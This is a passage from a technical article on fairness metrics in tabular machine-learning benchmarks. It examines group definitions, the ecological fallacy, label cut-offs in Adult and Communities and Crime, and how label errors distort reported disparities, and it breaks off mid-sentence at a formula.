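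Kim and colleagues' method concentrates on groups defined by one or two attributes, plus combinations with more than 1% of the towns, rather than trying to equalise predictions across all 1,180 groups. They concede that fairness for very small groups is hard to guarantee. One of their scores also gives such groups little weight. It multiplies the difference between a combination's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate by the combination's share of the rows, then reports the largest result. A combination with 1% of the towns can never contribute more than 0.01, however large the difference, so a low score is little evidence that small groups are treated fairly.

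#### Keeping the percentages

Another option is to keep age and race as numbers instead of forming groups. Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2026), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, point out that age isn't naturally a category, and that social scientists often work with race as a percentage of a population. They think machine learning researchers often cut such columns into categories for the convenience of their algorithms. In Communities and Crime, for example, a cut on the percentage of Black residents puts a town just above it in the same group as one where nearly everyone is Black, and in a different group from an almost identical town just below it.

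Without groups, there is no simple difference between two rates. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, instead measure how much the average prediction changes with a town's demographic profile:

DPVar = Var(E[f(X) | A])

Here f(X) is the predicted crime rate, A is the profile, and E[f(X) | A] is the average prediction for towns with that profile. DPVar is the variance of these averages, so it is zero when they are all equal. With only two groups, it would equal p(1 − p) × gap², where p is one group's share of the towns and gap is the difference between the two averages. For an even split, that is a quarter of the squared gap, so the measure is closely related to demographic parity.

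Petrulionyte and colleagues give each town a profile of ten percentages: four for race and ethnicity, four for age, one for residents born abroad and one for residents with limited English. Hardly any two towns will have the same ten values, so there are usually no matching towns whose predictions can be averaged. They therefore train a second model to estimate the average prediction for each profile. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but the measured disparity then depends on how well the second model fits, and they acknowledge that fitting it is difficult with many percentages. The gap between two halves of the dataset is a cruder measure, but anyone can recalculate it from the predictions, so it would be sensible to report both.

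#### Towns are not people

None of these measures describes a gap between Black and white people. Drawing conclusions about individuals from a pattern among the places where they live is called the ecological fallacy. An invented example with two towns of 10,000 people shows how such conclusions can be wrong.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| White residents | 9,000 | 6,000 |
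| Black victims of violent crime | 1 | 12 |
| White victims of violent crime | 18 | 48 |
| Victims per 10,000 residents | 19 | 60 |

Town B has more Black residents and about three times as much violent crime, but its Black residents are less often victims than its white residents. Of the 5,000 Black residents, 13 are victims, or 2.6 per 1,000, compared with 66 of the 15,000 white residents, or 4.4 per 1,000. The town totals can't show this, because they would be the same if 66 Black residents and 13 white residents were victims. They can't show the race of offenders either, since Communities and Crime records how many crimes happened in a town but not who committed them.

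If a classifier wrongly predicts high crime for a "black" town that is 90% white, most of the people affected are white. Each town also counts once, whether it has 10,000 residents or several million. A higher false positive rate for "black" towns therefore doesn't mean that the average Black person is more likely to live in a town wrongly predicted to have high crime. Checking that would require weighting each town by its number of Black residents.

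Petrulionyte and colleagues say that their results aren't a claim about individuals. It would help if more papers included this caveat, because "the racial gap on Communities and Crime" sounds like a statement about people rather than communities.

### When the recorded group is wrong

So far we have assumed that race, age and sex are recorded correctly, even though the groups made from them are arbitrary. If some of those entries are wrong, people end up in the wrong group, and the effect depends on whether the errors are in the training data or the test data.

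The FairRF experiments on Adult suggest that errors in the training data need not make predictions less fair. FairRF flips the recorded race or sex of randomly chosen people in the training data, and d'Alosio and Moussa let its search choose a share of between 10% and 100% of people. They compared it on 20 different splits with ordinary classifiers, which they tuned but trained on unaltered data. FairRF had the smallest demographic parity gap in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and attribute they tested, including both race and sex in Adult. The exception was age in Bank Marketing.

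This makes sense, because random switching makes the column less useful for predicting income, so a classifier tends to rely on it less. But the search also selected forests for their small gaps, while the ordinary classifiers weren't selected that way. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the wrong entries.

Kim and colleagues tested missing entries, which are a milder problem than wrong ones because they are easier to find. They deleted sensitive attributes from Adult at rates such as 1%. Their method kept incomplete rows and used whichever attributes remained, and it achieved a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than an older method that had to discard those rows. Discarding rows can lose a lot of data. If each of four attributes were missing independently for 10% of people, 34% of the rows would be lost.

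Wrong entries in the test data affect the measurement itself. Let r_A and r_B be the true rates of positive predictions in two groups. Suppose a share a of the people recorded in Group A really belong to B, and a share b of those recorded in Group B really belong to A. If the mistakes are unrelated to the predictions, the measured gap is:

[(1 − a)r_A + a·r_B] − [(1 − b)r_B + b·r_A] = (1 − a − b)(r_A − r_B)

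Random mistakes therefore make a gap look smaller than it is. The effect is greatest when one group is much larger than the other, because even a small share of the large group, if recorded wrongly, can make up much of the small one. The table uses Le Quy and colleagues' group sizes to show what would happen if 5% of each group had the wrong entry and the true gap were 12 points.

| Groups | Share of the smaller recorded group who don't belong there | Measured gap |
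|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | 10% | 10.5 points |
| Adult, white and non-white | 24% | 9.0 points |
| Bank Marketing, 25 to 60 and the rest | 53% | 5.6 points |

A bank is unlikely to have the wrong age group for 5% of its clients, so the last row is an extreme case. Race in Adult is harder to judge, since it comes from a survey and none of the sources discussed here gives an error rate for it. Mistakes may also be related to the predictions. If survey staff more often recorded high-earning non-white people as white, for instance, the formula would no longer hold, and the measured gap could be larger than the true one.

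## How much depends on where the line between the two labels is drawn?

Bank Marketing's label is naturally a yes or a no, but the labels in Adult and in Communities and Crime began as numbers that somebody split into two classes. Adult's cut-off is $50,000, so a person who earned $49,000 has the same label as one who earned $5,000. Communities and Crime came with a crime rate and no cut-off. Fabris and colleagues write that the dataset's compiler wanted to help police departments find similar communities and learn from each other, which doesn't require sorting towns into two classes.

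Moving a cut-off changes the label of everyone between the old cut-off and the new one. It also changes the base rates, usually by different amounts across groups, and gives the classifier a different task to learn.

### Adult at $50,000

The median US income in 1994 was $26,000. Ding and colleagues found that the $50,000 line was at the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. About 24% of all people were therefore above the line, but only about 12% of Black people and 11% of women.

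They also trained a logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted inputs, on the original Adult data. The table compares its accuracy with the accuracy of predicting "no" for everybody, which can be calculated from the percentiles.

| | Always predicting "no" | Logistic regression | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | about 76% | 85% | 9 points |
| Black people | about 88% | 91.4% | 3 points |
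| Women | about 89% | 92.7% | 4 points |

The accuracies for Black people and women are higher than the overall figure, although classifiers often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. They are higher because so few people in these two groups have a positive label. A classifier that predicts a negative label for every woman in Adult is nearly always right, even if it has learned nothing about which women earn more. The overall accuracy implies about 81% for men, so a paper that compared accuracy by sex would report a figure more than 11 points higher for women.

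The logistic regression makes about 38% fewer errors overall than always predicting "no", 34% fewer for women and 28% fewer for Black people. The percentiles are rounded and describe the US population instead of the rows in Adult, so the difference between 38% and 34% may not be meaningful. But these results don't suggest that the classifier is especially good at predicting the incomes of women or Black people. Always predicting "no" would be 89% accurate for women, but its TPR would be zero because it would miss every woman above the line.

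The rarity of positive labels can also hide how much a fairness method harms predictions. In *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021) train decision trees to give similar people the same prediction. They point out that a constant prediction is 75.4% accurate on Adult's test set, so they also report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative labels, which is 50% for any constant prediction.

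| | Ordinary random forest | Their fair tree | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, accuracy | 82.8% | 80.8% | 2 points |
| Adult, balanced accuracy | 70.3% | 61.9% | 8 points |
| Communities and Crime, accuracy | 81.0% | 79.5% | 1.5 points |
| Communities and Crime, balanced accuracy | 81.0% | 79.4% | 1.6 points |

The two measures agree on Communities and Crime because Ranzato and colleagues drew the line between the labels at the median, which makes half the labels positive. On Adult, the performance loss looks only a quarter as large under ordinary accuracy as under the other measure.

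### What happens when the cut-off moves

Ding and colleagues used the dollar incomes in their reconstruction of Adult to create versions of the dataset with cut-offs from $6,000 to about $70,000. They trained gradient boosted trees, a classifier in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, on each version and measured accuracy and the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps between men and women. All three measures varied substantially with the cut-off. They conclude that $50,000 is a rather extreme choice and that it often understates the broader picture.

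Some of this follows from arithmetic. The gap in base rates at a cut-off t is:

P(income > t | men) − P(income > t | women)

At a very low cut-off nearly everyone is positive, and at a very high one nearly everyone is negative, so the gap is close to zero at both ends and must be largest somewhere in between. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), a paper on the limits of fairness criteria, reports a gap of 0.199 at $50,000.

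Ding and colleagues then applied three fairness methods at each cut-off, with demographic parity as the goal:

- The pre-processing method was the one by Zemel and colleagues, which re-encodes the data.
- The in-processing method retrains the classifier repeatedly, with penalties for unequal predictions, and combines the results.
- The post-processing method, by Hardt and colleagues, adjusts the finished predictions for each group.

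Achieving demographic parity cost much more accuracy near $25,000 than near $50,000. A perfect classifier, whose demographic parity gap equals the gap in base rates, shows why the position matters. To equalise its rates of positive predictions, somebody has to make some of its correct predictions wrong, and the cheapest way is to change predictions in the smaller group. The minimum loss of accuracy is therefore:

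smaller group's share of the rows × gap in base rates

Women make up about a third of Adult, so the minimum loss of accuracy at the $50,000 cut-off is 0.33 × 0.199 (the gap in base rates), or 6.6 percentage points. If the gap were 0.35 (an invented figure) at some lower cut-off, the minimum would be 11.6 points. A real classifier already makes errors, so its loss will differ, but the same method can appear to lose a little accuracy or a lot depending on the cut-off.

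The two criteria also conflicted more as the cut-off rose. When the in-processing method enforced demographic parity, the equal opportunity gap grew steadily, probably because the share of men above the cut-off became larger relative to the share of women. Suppose 80% of men and 60% of women are above a low cut-off, and a method predicts "yes" for 70% of each group. It can find every woman above the cut-off but at most 87.5% of the men. At $50,000, where about 30% of men and 11% of women are positive, a method that predicts "yes" for 20% of each group could still find every such woman but at most two thirds of the men. A researcher who tested only one cut-off could therefore reach quite different conclusions about whether demographic parity and equal opportunity are compatible, depending on which cut-off they chose.

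At high cut-offs, the confidence intervals for equal opportunity became so wide that the methods were difficult to compare. The test set had 13,755 people, which should include about 500 women above $50,000. If only 3% of women were above a higher cut-off, there would be about 140, and the women's TPR would be calculated from them alone. Demographic parity is less affected because it uses everyone in the group.

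Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal opportunity as the goal, leaving out the pre-processing method because it isn't designed for that criterion. The results were very similar.

#### How far the result extends

The experiment shows that conclusions can depend on the cut-off, but it covers only one dataset and one small base model with five trees. It compares men with women and doesn't test race. It also seems to use a single random split, so the intervals don't include the variation from training on different rows. Ding and colleagues tuned the pre-processing method at $50,000 and kept those settings for every other cut-off. If the method does badly at $25,000, the settings may partly explain why.

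Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) address some of these omissions in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*. They mainly studied how anonymising data affects fairness, but they also moved the cut-off in three datasets: the reconstructed Adult, a newer census dataset and COMPAS, where the cut-off applies to a risk score instead of income. They used a different version of boosted trees, tested both sex and race, and averaged results over 40 runs. With and without anonymisation, the gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity tended to be largest at middle cut-offs and smaller below the 30th percentile or above the 70th. When the Adult cut-off was the median income, the ordinary classifier's demographic parity gap by sex was about 0.38, nearly twice the gap in base rates at $50,000.

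So the variation in the gaps isn't limited to Ding and colleagues' model or to Adult. But Arcolezi and colleagues didn't test any fairness methods, so their results can't show whether the accuracy lost by using a method, or the ranking of methods, changes in the same way on other data.

They recommend avoiding median splits because these tend to maximise disparities. That is questionable advice for a benchmark. A gap can shrink because hardly anyone has a positive label, without the classifier becoming fairer, and choosing a cut-off because it gives small gaps comes close to choosing the result. Their other suggestion, to test several cut-offs, is better.

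Neither experiment can identify the right cut-off, because nobody makes a decision based on whether a person earns more than $50,000. The same cut-off also divides people differently over time. In the 2018 census data that Ding and colleagues released, about 63% of people are at or below $50,000, compared with 76% in 1994.

#### Can the disadvantaged group change?

With some distributions, moving the cut-off changes which group is behind. *Local Law 144* (2023), an analysis of ways to audit hiring software, gives an artificial example in which two groups of candidates have the same average score of 50 but one group's scores are more spread out. Take standard deviations of 6 for Group A and 14 for Group B:

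| Cut-off | Group A above it | Group B above it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 76% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 5% | 24% |

With the same scores, Group B is 19 points behind at the low cut-off and 19 points ahead at the high one. This shows only that a reversal is possible, but it would be worth checking for one in Adult's usual age grouping, which combines people under 25 with people over 60 and so may have an unusual spread of incomes.

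### Communities and Crime: the median or the 70th percentile?

There is no official cut-off, so researchers have picked different ones. Several use the median. Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak (2025), in *On the Correlation Between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models*, put the median at 374, which must be the rate per 100,000 residents. Ranzato and colleagues also use the median, as does *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021), a paper on re-encoding data to hide the sensitive attribute.

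Other papers follow *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), which set the cut-off at the 70th percentile so that the positive label would mark relatively high-crime towns. Always predicting low crime is then wrong for 30% of towns, compared with 50% at the median. About 400 of the 1,994 towns lie between the two cut-offs, so their labels depend on which cut-off a paper uses.

Later papers interpreted "70" in different ways. Brahmbhatt and colleagues put the cut-off at the 70th percentile. *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (2019) gives the positive label to the 70% of towns with the most crime, which puts the cut-off at the 30th percentile. Le Quy and colleagues cite *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* for their cut-off, but label a town high-crime if its crime rate, rescaled in the dataset to run from 0 to 1, is above 0.7. They seem to have mistaken a percentile for a value. Their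 cut-off is roughly 1,700 violent crimes per 100,000 residents, more than four times the median, and only 6.1% of towns exceed it.

The cut-offs produce very different base rates:

| Cut-off | High-crime towns | High-crime rate in each group | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (*Fair Normalizing Flows*) | 50% | 71% and 18% | 53 points | 4 |
| 70th percentile (Brahmbhatt and colleagues) | 30% | 64% and 16% | 48 points | 4 |
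| 0.7 on the rescaled range (Le Quy and colleagues) | 6.1% | 11.1% and 0.7% | 10 points | 15 |

The middle row of the table is based on Brahmbhatt and colleagues, who report positive rates of 36% and 84% for the two groups, with 71% of towns in the second group. That makes 70% of all towns positive, so their positive label almost certainly means low crime, and the table shows the remainders, 64% and 16%.

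The groups differ as well. Brahmbhatt and colleagues separate towns with a white majority from the rest, while Le Quy and colleagues divide towns using their low threshold for the share of Black residents. The base rates in *Fair Normalizing Flows* imply that its groups contain about 60% and 40% of the towns, a split that matches neither of the others. The table therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the label cut-off alone, and the small change between the first two rows could easily be due to the grouping.

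However, the drop to 10 points is mostly due to the cut-off. Even if all 122 of Le Quy and colleagues' high-crime towns were among the 1,038 in their "black" group, that group's base rate would be 11.8% and the other group's would be zero, so the gap would be 11.8 points. The actual gap of 10 points is therefore close to the largest possible in that direction. The ratio is much higher than in the other two rows, so a paper could describe the same towns as nearly equal or extremely unequal, depending on whether it reports the difference or the ratio.

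Accuracy is just as hard to compare. With the line at the median, 90% would be a very good score, since Ranzato and colleagues' random forest got 81%. With Le Quy and colleagues' cut-off, 90% would be worse than predicting low crime for every town, which scores 93.9%. Their cut-off also leaves only seven high-crime towns in the "non-black" group. A test split with a fifth of the data would contain one or two of them, so the group's TPR would depend on whether the classifier got those right.

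Researchers can avoid choosing a cut-off by predicting the number itself rather than a label. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) predicts the logarithm of income from newer Californian census data and compares the whole distribution of predictions across racial groups. This works for demographic parity, but reporting a TPR gap on these datasets still requires a cut-off.

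## What do wrong labels do to a reported disparity?

A wrong label in the test data changes the error rates that researchers calculate from the predictions, but it doesn't affect the classifier. A wrong label in the training data can change the predictions, because the classifier learns from it. Results on Adult, Bank Marketing and Communities and Crime can have both problems at once, since researchers usually split one file into training and test data and any errors end up in both parts.

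### Wrong labels in the test data

Suppose the test set for a trained classifier contains some wrong labels. For one group, let p be the true base rate, a the share of truly positive members recorded as negative, and b the share of truly negative members recorded as positive. Assume that among members with the same true label, a wrong label is equally likely whatever the classifier predicted.

The recorded positives then come from two sources. Some members, a share p(1 − a) of the group, are truly positive, and the classifier finds them at its true TPR. Others, a share (1 − p)b, are truly negative, and the classifier predicts positive for them at its FPR. The TPR that a researcher would calculate is therefore:

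observed TPR = [p(1 − a) × TPR + (1 − p)b × FPR] / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b]

Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 in both groups, and 5% of labels are wrong in each direction. The groups differ only in their base rates, which are 0.3 and 0.1. With 2,000 members in each group, the expected numbers are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive members | 600 | 200 |
| Truly positive with a positive label | 570 | 190 |
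| Of these, predicted positive | 456 | 152 |
| Truly negative with a positive label | 70 | 90 |
| Of these, predicted positive | 7 | 9 |
| Observed TPR | 463/640 = 0.72 | 161/280 = 0.575 |

A paper would report an equal opportunity gap of about 0.15 where none exists, even though the labels are equally reliable in both groups. Another way to write the formula makes the reason clearer:

observed TPR = TPR − c × (TPR − FPR)

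Here c is the share of recorded positives that are really negative. It is 11% in Group A (70 of 640) and 32% in Group B (90 of 280), because Group B has more negatives that can be mislabeled and fewer real positives. The loss also grows with the difference between TPR and FPR, so wrong labels lower a good classifier's score more than a poor one's.

Wrong labels can also hide a real gap. If the classifier found every truly positive member of Group B, its observed TPR there would be 199/280, or 0.71. The two groups would look almost equal, although Group B's true TPR would be 0.20 higher than Group A's.

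Only b distorts the TPR. If b is zero, the recorded positives are a random sample of the real ones, so the observed TPR equals the true one whatever the value of a. That is fairly reassuring for Adult, where the most likely error, under-reported income, raises only a. Under-reporting does distort the FPR, but not by much. With a at 5% and b at zero, the observed FPRs in the example would be 0.115 and 0.104 instead of 0.10 in both groups.

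Adult may still have some errors in the other direction, for instance from imputed incomes. With base rates like those of men and women in Adult (about 31% and 11%), even 1% of wrong labels in each direction would give the classifier in the example a false gap of about 4 percentage points.

Wrong labels distort the true positive rate (TPR) much more when positive labels are rare. If three of the seven towns labelled high-crime in Le Quy and colleagues' "non-black" group were really low-crime, only 0.3% of the group's low-crime towns would be mislabelled, but its expected TPR would fall from 0.80 to 0.50.

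The wrong labels don't change the demographic parity gap. In the example, the classifier predicts positive for 620 members of Group A and 340 of Group B, so the rates are 0.31 and 0.17. With correct labels, 480 of Group A's 620 positive predictions count as right and 140 as false alarms. With the wrong labels, 463 count as right and 157 as false alarms, but the total is still 620.

### Flipping test labels on purpose

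In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of wrong test labels. They trained a classifier, flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random and, without retraining, recalculated its scores for the largest and smallest group in each dataset.

The main score was calibration error. Classifiers usually produce a probability before they give a yes or no, and a well-calibrated one is right about 95% of the time when it is 95% confident. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across ten bins of predictions, grouped by confidence.

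Flipping 10% of the labels in an income dataset changed the calibration error by at least 20% in relative terms, so an error of 0.050 might become 0.060. Adebayo and colleagues call the dataset Adult in their results, but their table of datasets lists ACSIncome, which has 195,665 rows. They explain in an appendix that they used the newer census data from Ding and colleagues, restricted to California in 2018. The 20% figure therefore wasn't measured on the 1994 Adult data.

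Across their experiments, the relative change was on average 1.5 times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. They explain that flipping even a few labels can strongly affect a small group. That is true of any single run, but it doesn't fully explain a difference in averages, since flipping 10% of labels at random flips about 10% in every group. The groups may also have differed in their base rates or in how well calibrated the classifier initially was, either of which could make the relative changes differ even between groups of the same size.

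The experiment also gives little information about the size of a gap, because it scores each group separately. Two groups' errors could both rise by 20% or more while the difference between them hardly changed.

### Wrong labels in the training data

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) did the opposite. They flipped labels in the training and validation data but left the test labels alone, so any change in the gap had to come from the classifier. They flipped only positive labels in the disadvantaged group, which they took to be women in Adult and towns outside the "Caucasian" group in Communities and Crime. In the crime data, they split the towns at the median and coded low crime as positive.

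The table gives the average TPRs for logistic regression over ten runs. (Some gaps differ slightly from the TPRs shown because of rounding.)

| Positive labels flipped | Adult: women | Adult: men | Gap | Crime: other towns | Crime: "Caucasian" towns | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 80% | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
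| 100% | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

In Adult, flipping a fifth of women's positive labels more than doubled the gap, to 0.21, the same gap that resulted from removing every woman from the training data. Women's TPR fell by about a quarter, more than the share of labels flipped, probably because the classifier predicts "yes" only when the probability is above 50%. If 60% of women with a certain education and working week earn more than $50,000, it will predict "yes" for all of them. Flipping 20% of those positive labels lowers the share labelled positive to 48%, so it will predict "no" for all of them.

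The increase at 20% in Communities and Crime wasn't statistically significant. Only about 15 of the roughly 200 towns in the test split were low-crime towns in the disadvantaged group, so that group's TPR varied a lot from run to run. The increases at 80% and 100% were large enough to be clear despite this variation.

The wrong labels would have been hard to detect from an overall score. Even when Ceccon and colleagues flipped every positive label among the women in Adult's training data, balanced accuracy fell only from 0.77 to 0.73.

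The demographic parity gap in Adult also rose, from 0.18 to 0.20, when they flipped 20% of the labels.

#### How the classifier knew which labels to copy

The classifiers in these experiments didn't have the sensitive attribute as an input, so they could learn to treat women differently only through proxies, such as "husband" and "wife" in Adult's relationship column. Ceccon and colleagues measured the strength of the proxies by training another classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from the remaining columns. On AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.93 for sex in Adult and 0.98 for race in Communities and Crime.

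The same flips widened the gap much less where proxies were weak. In newer census data on employment, the AUC for predicting race was 0.68, and the gap grew only from 0.05 to 0.09 even when every positive label in the disadvantaged group was flipped. Removing the strongest proxies from Adult one by one also made the gap less sensitive to flipped labels.

But a gap can stay stable while the TPR falls sharply in both groups. In COMPAS, where the AUC was 0.69, the gap was 0.17 with no flips and 0.15 with all of them. The classifier couldn't easily tell the groups apart, so it learned to predict fewer positives in both. The TPR fell from 0.68 to 0.07 in the disadvantaged group and from 0.85 to 0.22 in the other.

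### Fairness methods trained on wrong labels

Ceccon and colleagues used ordinary classifiers without fairness methods. A fairness method might do better because it can close a gap that wrong labels would otherwise open, but it might also do worse because it relies on the same wrong labels to detect a gap.

Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, found both results in Adult, depending on which labels were wrong. They used an in-processing method that retrains a logistic regression with penalties for unequal rates. In one experiment they flipped positive labels to negative among the women in the training data, and in another they flipped negative labels to positive among the men. They fitted a straight line relating the gap to the share of flipped labels. A slope of 0.5 means that flipping 10% of the labels adds about 5 percentage points to the gap.

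| Criterion the method enforced | Slope, women's positives flipped | Slope, men's negatives flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.007 | 0.001 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.019 | 0.544 |
| Equal FPR | 0.059 | 0.028 |
| Equalized odds | 0.056 | 0.575 |

The large difference in the equal opportunity row follows from the formula for the observed TPR. Flipping women's positives at random raises a but not b, so the remaining positives are a representative sample of high-earning women. The observed TPR is therefore roughly right, and the method can equalise it. Ceccon and colleagues' classifiers were not constrained to equalise TPR, so the same kind of error produced a wide gap.

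About 69% of men have a negative label, so flipping a tenth of those labels to positive makes about 18% of men's recorded positives wrong. Men's true positive rate (TPR) is then lower on the recorded labels than on the correct ones. A method that equalizes the recorded TPRs therefore leaves men with a higher TPR than women on the correct labels, a gap that doesn't appear in the training data.

Demographic parity held in both experiments because the method doesn't need labels to enforce it, but wrong labels can still make the classifier worse in other ways. Liao and Naghizadeh show mathematically that wrong labels in the disadvantaged group shift the decision threshold more under demographic parity than under equal opportunity when few members of that group are positive. They also found that fairness constraints sometimes made classifiers more accurate on the original test labels, perhaps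 because the constraints reduced overfitting to the wrong training labels.

#### Noise in both directions

In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2021) flipped training labels in Adult at different rates for each sex: 15% of women's labels in one class and 45% in the other, and 55% and 35% of men's. They trained a logistic regression to satisfy equalized odds to within 2 percentage points, then measured the gaps between the sexes in true positive rate and false positive rate on unaltered test labels. The larger of the two gaps was 0.47 points after training on the original labels and averaged 8.36 points after training on the flipped ones.

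Those error rates are extreme, and nothing suggests that Adult's real labels are nearly that bad. But milder noise also had an effect. The gap was 3.91 points when Wang and colleagues flipped only 10% of women's labels and none of men's.

A fairness constraint can also harm the group with the correct labels. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of women's labels, left men's unchanged, and required equal TPRs. The constraint lowered accuracy for men from 80.4% to 73.0%. The published rates fit these accuracies only if the positive class in this experiment was an income of $50,000 or less. On that reading, the constrained classifier correctly identified only 16% of the men who earned more than $50,000, compared with 53% for the unconstrained one. Error rates were similar for the two sexes largely because the constrained classifier missed most high earners of both sexes.

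### Do artificial flips resemble real errors?

All these experiments choose labels to flip by chance, sometimes within one group or one class. Real errors are unlikely to be so random.

In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) compared random noise with noise aimed at a subgroup on 15 tabular datasets, which include newer census data but none of the three datasets discussed here. Random noise had surprisingly little effect on the best models. The average accuracy of CatBoost, a program that builds gradient boosted trees, fell from 85.1% to 83.6% when 30% to 40% of the training labels were wrong.

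The overall share of wrong labels is a poor predictor of the harm they do. For the aimed noise, Jackson and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in one subgroup, such as people in poverty, mostly in one direction. This changed only about 7% of all labels, but the AUC of ResNet, a neural network, fell by 4.4% on average, almost as much as the 5% drop when 30% to 40% of all labels were wrong at random.

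Random label noise sometimes worsened fairness. In a dataset about colleges, 30% random noise nearly doubled one classifier's equalized odds gap between veterans and others, from 0.065 to 0.124. In a hospital dataset, the same amount of noise slightly reduced the gap.

Noise aimed at one subgroup is closer to a real bias, but it still gives everyone in that subgroup the same chance of a wrong label. Many real errors in Adult and Communities and Crime are probably close to the cut-off, whereas a random flip in Adult is as likely to affect someone who earns $200,000 as someone just above the cut-off.

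Label errors near a cut-off may distort a reported disparity less than random ones, because the classifier is probably unsure about those cases. In the example with the false gap of 0.15, the classifier predicted positive for 10% of the mislabelled negatives. If these were borderline cases and it predicted positive for 40% of them, the false gap would be about 0.085. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may be less harmful than their label flips.

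Other real errors may be worse, because a classifier can learn them. Suppose 100 towns have high crime, but the police in 30 of them record few assaults, and these 30 share features such as a small budget. A classifier that learns this pattern will predict high crime for the other 70 and low crime for the 30. Its TPR is 100% on the recorded labels and 70% in reality. If most of the 30 towns are in one racial group, there could be a large TPR gap between groups that the recorded labels don't show.

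Ceccon and colleagues warn that biased labels can easily go unnoticed when the training and test data share the same bias. This warning applies much better to errors that follow a pattern, which their random flips don't reproduce. Random flips would be easier to notice. If they had also flipped 20% of women's positive labels in the test data, the remaining positives would still have been a random sample, so women's TPR would still have been about 0.40.

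None of these experiments starts from clean data, either. Liao and Naghizadeh acknowledge that they treated the existing labels as correct because they had nothing better, and the other experiments also treat their datasets' labels as correct. "No flips" therefore means no errors beyond those already in the dataset.

A more realistic test on Adult should be possible, since Ding and colleagues' reconstruction includes incomes in dollars. A researcher could lower some incomes by plausible amounts, reapply the $50,000 cut-off and retrain the classifier. As with real under-reporting, the wrong labels would then all be for people with incomes just above $50,000 who are recorded as earning less.

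### What corrections need to know

If errors are unrelated to predictions, correcting an observed TPR takes only one unknown number per group, the rate b at which negatives get a positive label. Rearranging the earlier formula gives:

true TPR = (recorded positives predicted positive − b × all positive predictions) / (recorded positives − b × group size)

For Group B in the example, this is (161 − 0.05 × 340) / (280 − 0.05 × 2,000) = 144/180 = 0.80, which is correct. But the answer depends heavily on b:

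| Assumed b in both groups | Group A's TPR | Group B's TPR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.05, in Group A's favour |
| 5% (correct) | 0.80 | 0.80 | None |
| 6% | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.06, in Group B's favour |

An error of one percentage point in b is enough to create a gap in either direction. For Adult and Communities and Crime, nobody seems to know b that precisely, let alone separately for each group.

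#### Estimating the error rates from the data

Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the rates without any outside information. They trained a classifier on the noisy labels. Then, for each group and class, they averaged the classifier's predicted probability of that class over the people labeled with it. If someone labeled negative had a predicted probability of being positive that exceeded the average for people labeled positive, the method counted the negative label as probably wrong.

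This can mistake an unusual person's correct label for an error. For example, a woman who earns $60,000 in a low-paid occupation may look mislabelled when she isn't. If one group's incomes are harder to predict, its labels may also appear less reliable than they are.

They used the estimates in two corrections. The first changes the penalty for each mistake in training, so that on average it equals the penalty the classifier would have received with correct labels. For a recorded positive, the new penalty is:

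[(1 − b) × penalty if positive − a × penalty if negative] / (1 − a − b)

When a and b are large, the first correction divides by a small number, which magnifies chance differences. For men in the main experiment, a + b was 0.9, so the division multiplied everything by ten. The second correction, called peer loss, also subtracts a penalty calculated from randomly matched predictions and labels, which removes the benefit of always predicting the most common label. It needs a + b for each group, and the base rates if the classes are unbalanced.

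In the main Adult experiment, the corrections cut the equalized odds gap from 8.36 points to between 1.2 and 1.7, with either true or estimated error rates. This drop probably overstates the benefit, because three of the four corrected versions were between 75% and 77% accurate, about the same as predicting "no" for everyone, which would satisfy equalized odds perfectly. Only the first correction with the true error rates was clearly more accurate, at 81%.

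When Wang and colleagues flipped only women's labels, the results were mixed:

| Women's labels flipped | Gap without correction | Changed penalties | Peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.91 points | 5.15 | 1.41 |
| 20% | 3.83 | 3.98 | 1.49 |
| 30% | 7.23 | 3.63 | 1.22 |
| 40% | 5.14 | 1.13 | 3.10 |

Changing the penalties widened the gap at 10% noise, the tested level closest to a plausible rate for Adult. Peer loss helped at every noise level.

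Both corrections made the results worse on the original Adult data. Changing the penalties raised the gap from 0.47 to 3.51 points and lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0%, while peer loss raised the gap to 3.76 points and lowered accuracy to 81.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the extra step of estimating the error rates. That is plausible, but the test labels came from the same file as the training labels, so a correction that did undo errors in Adult would also score worse for disagreeing with the test labels.

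There is a further problem with how Wang and colleagues correct the TPR itself. Their formula for the first correction is:

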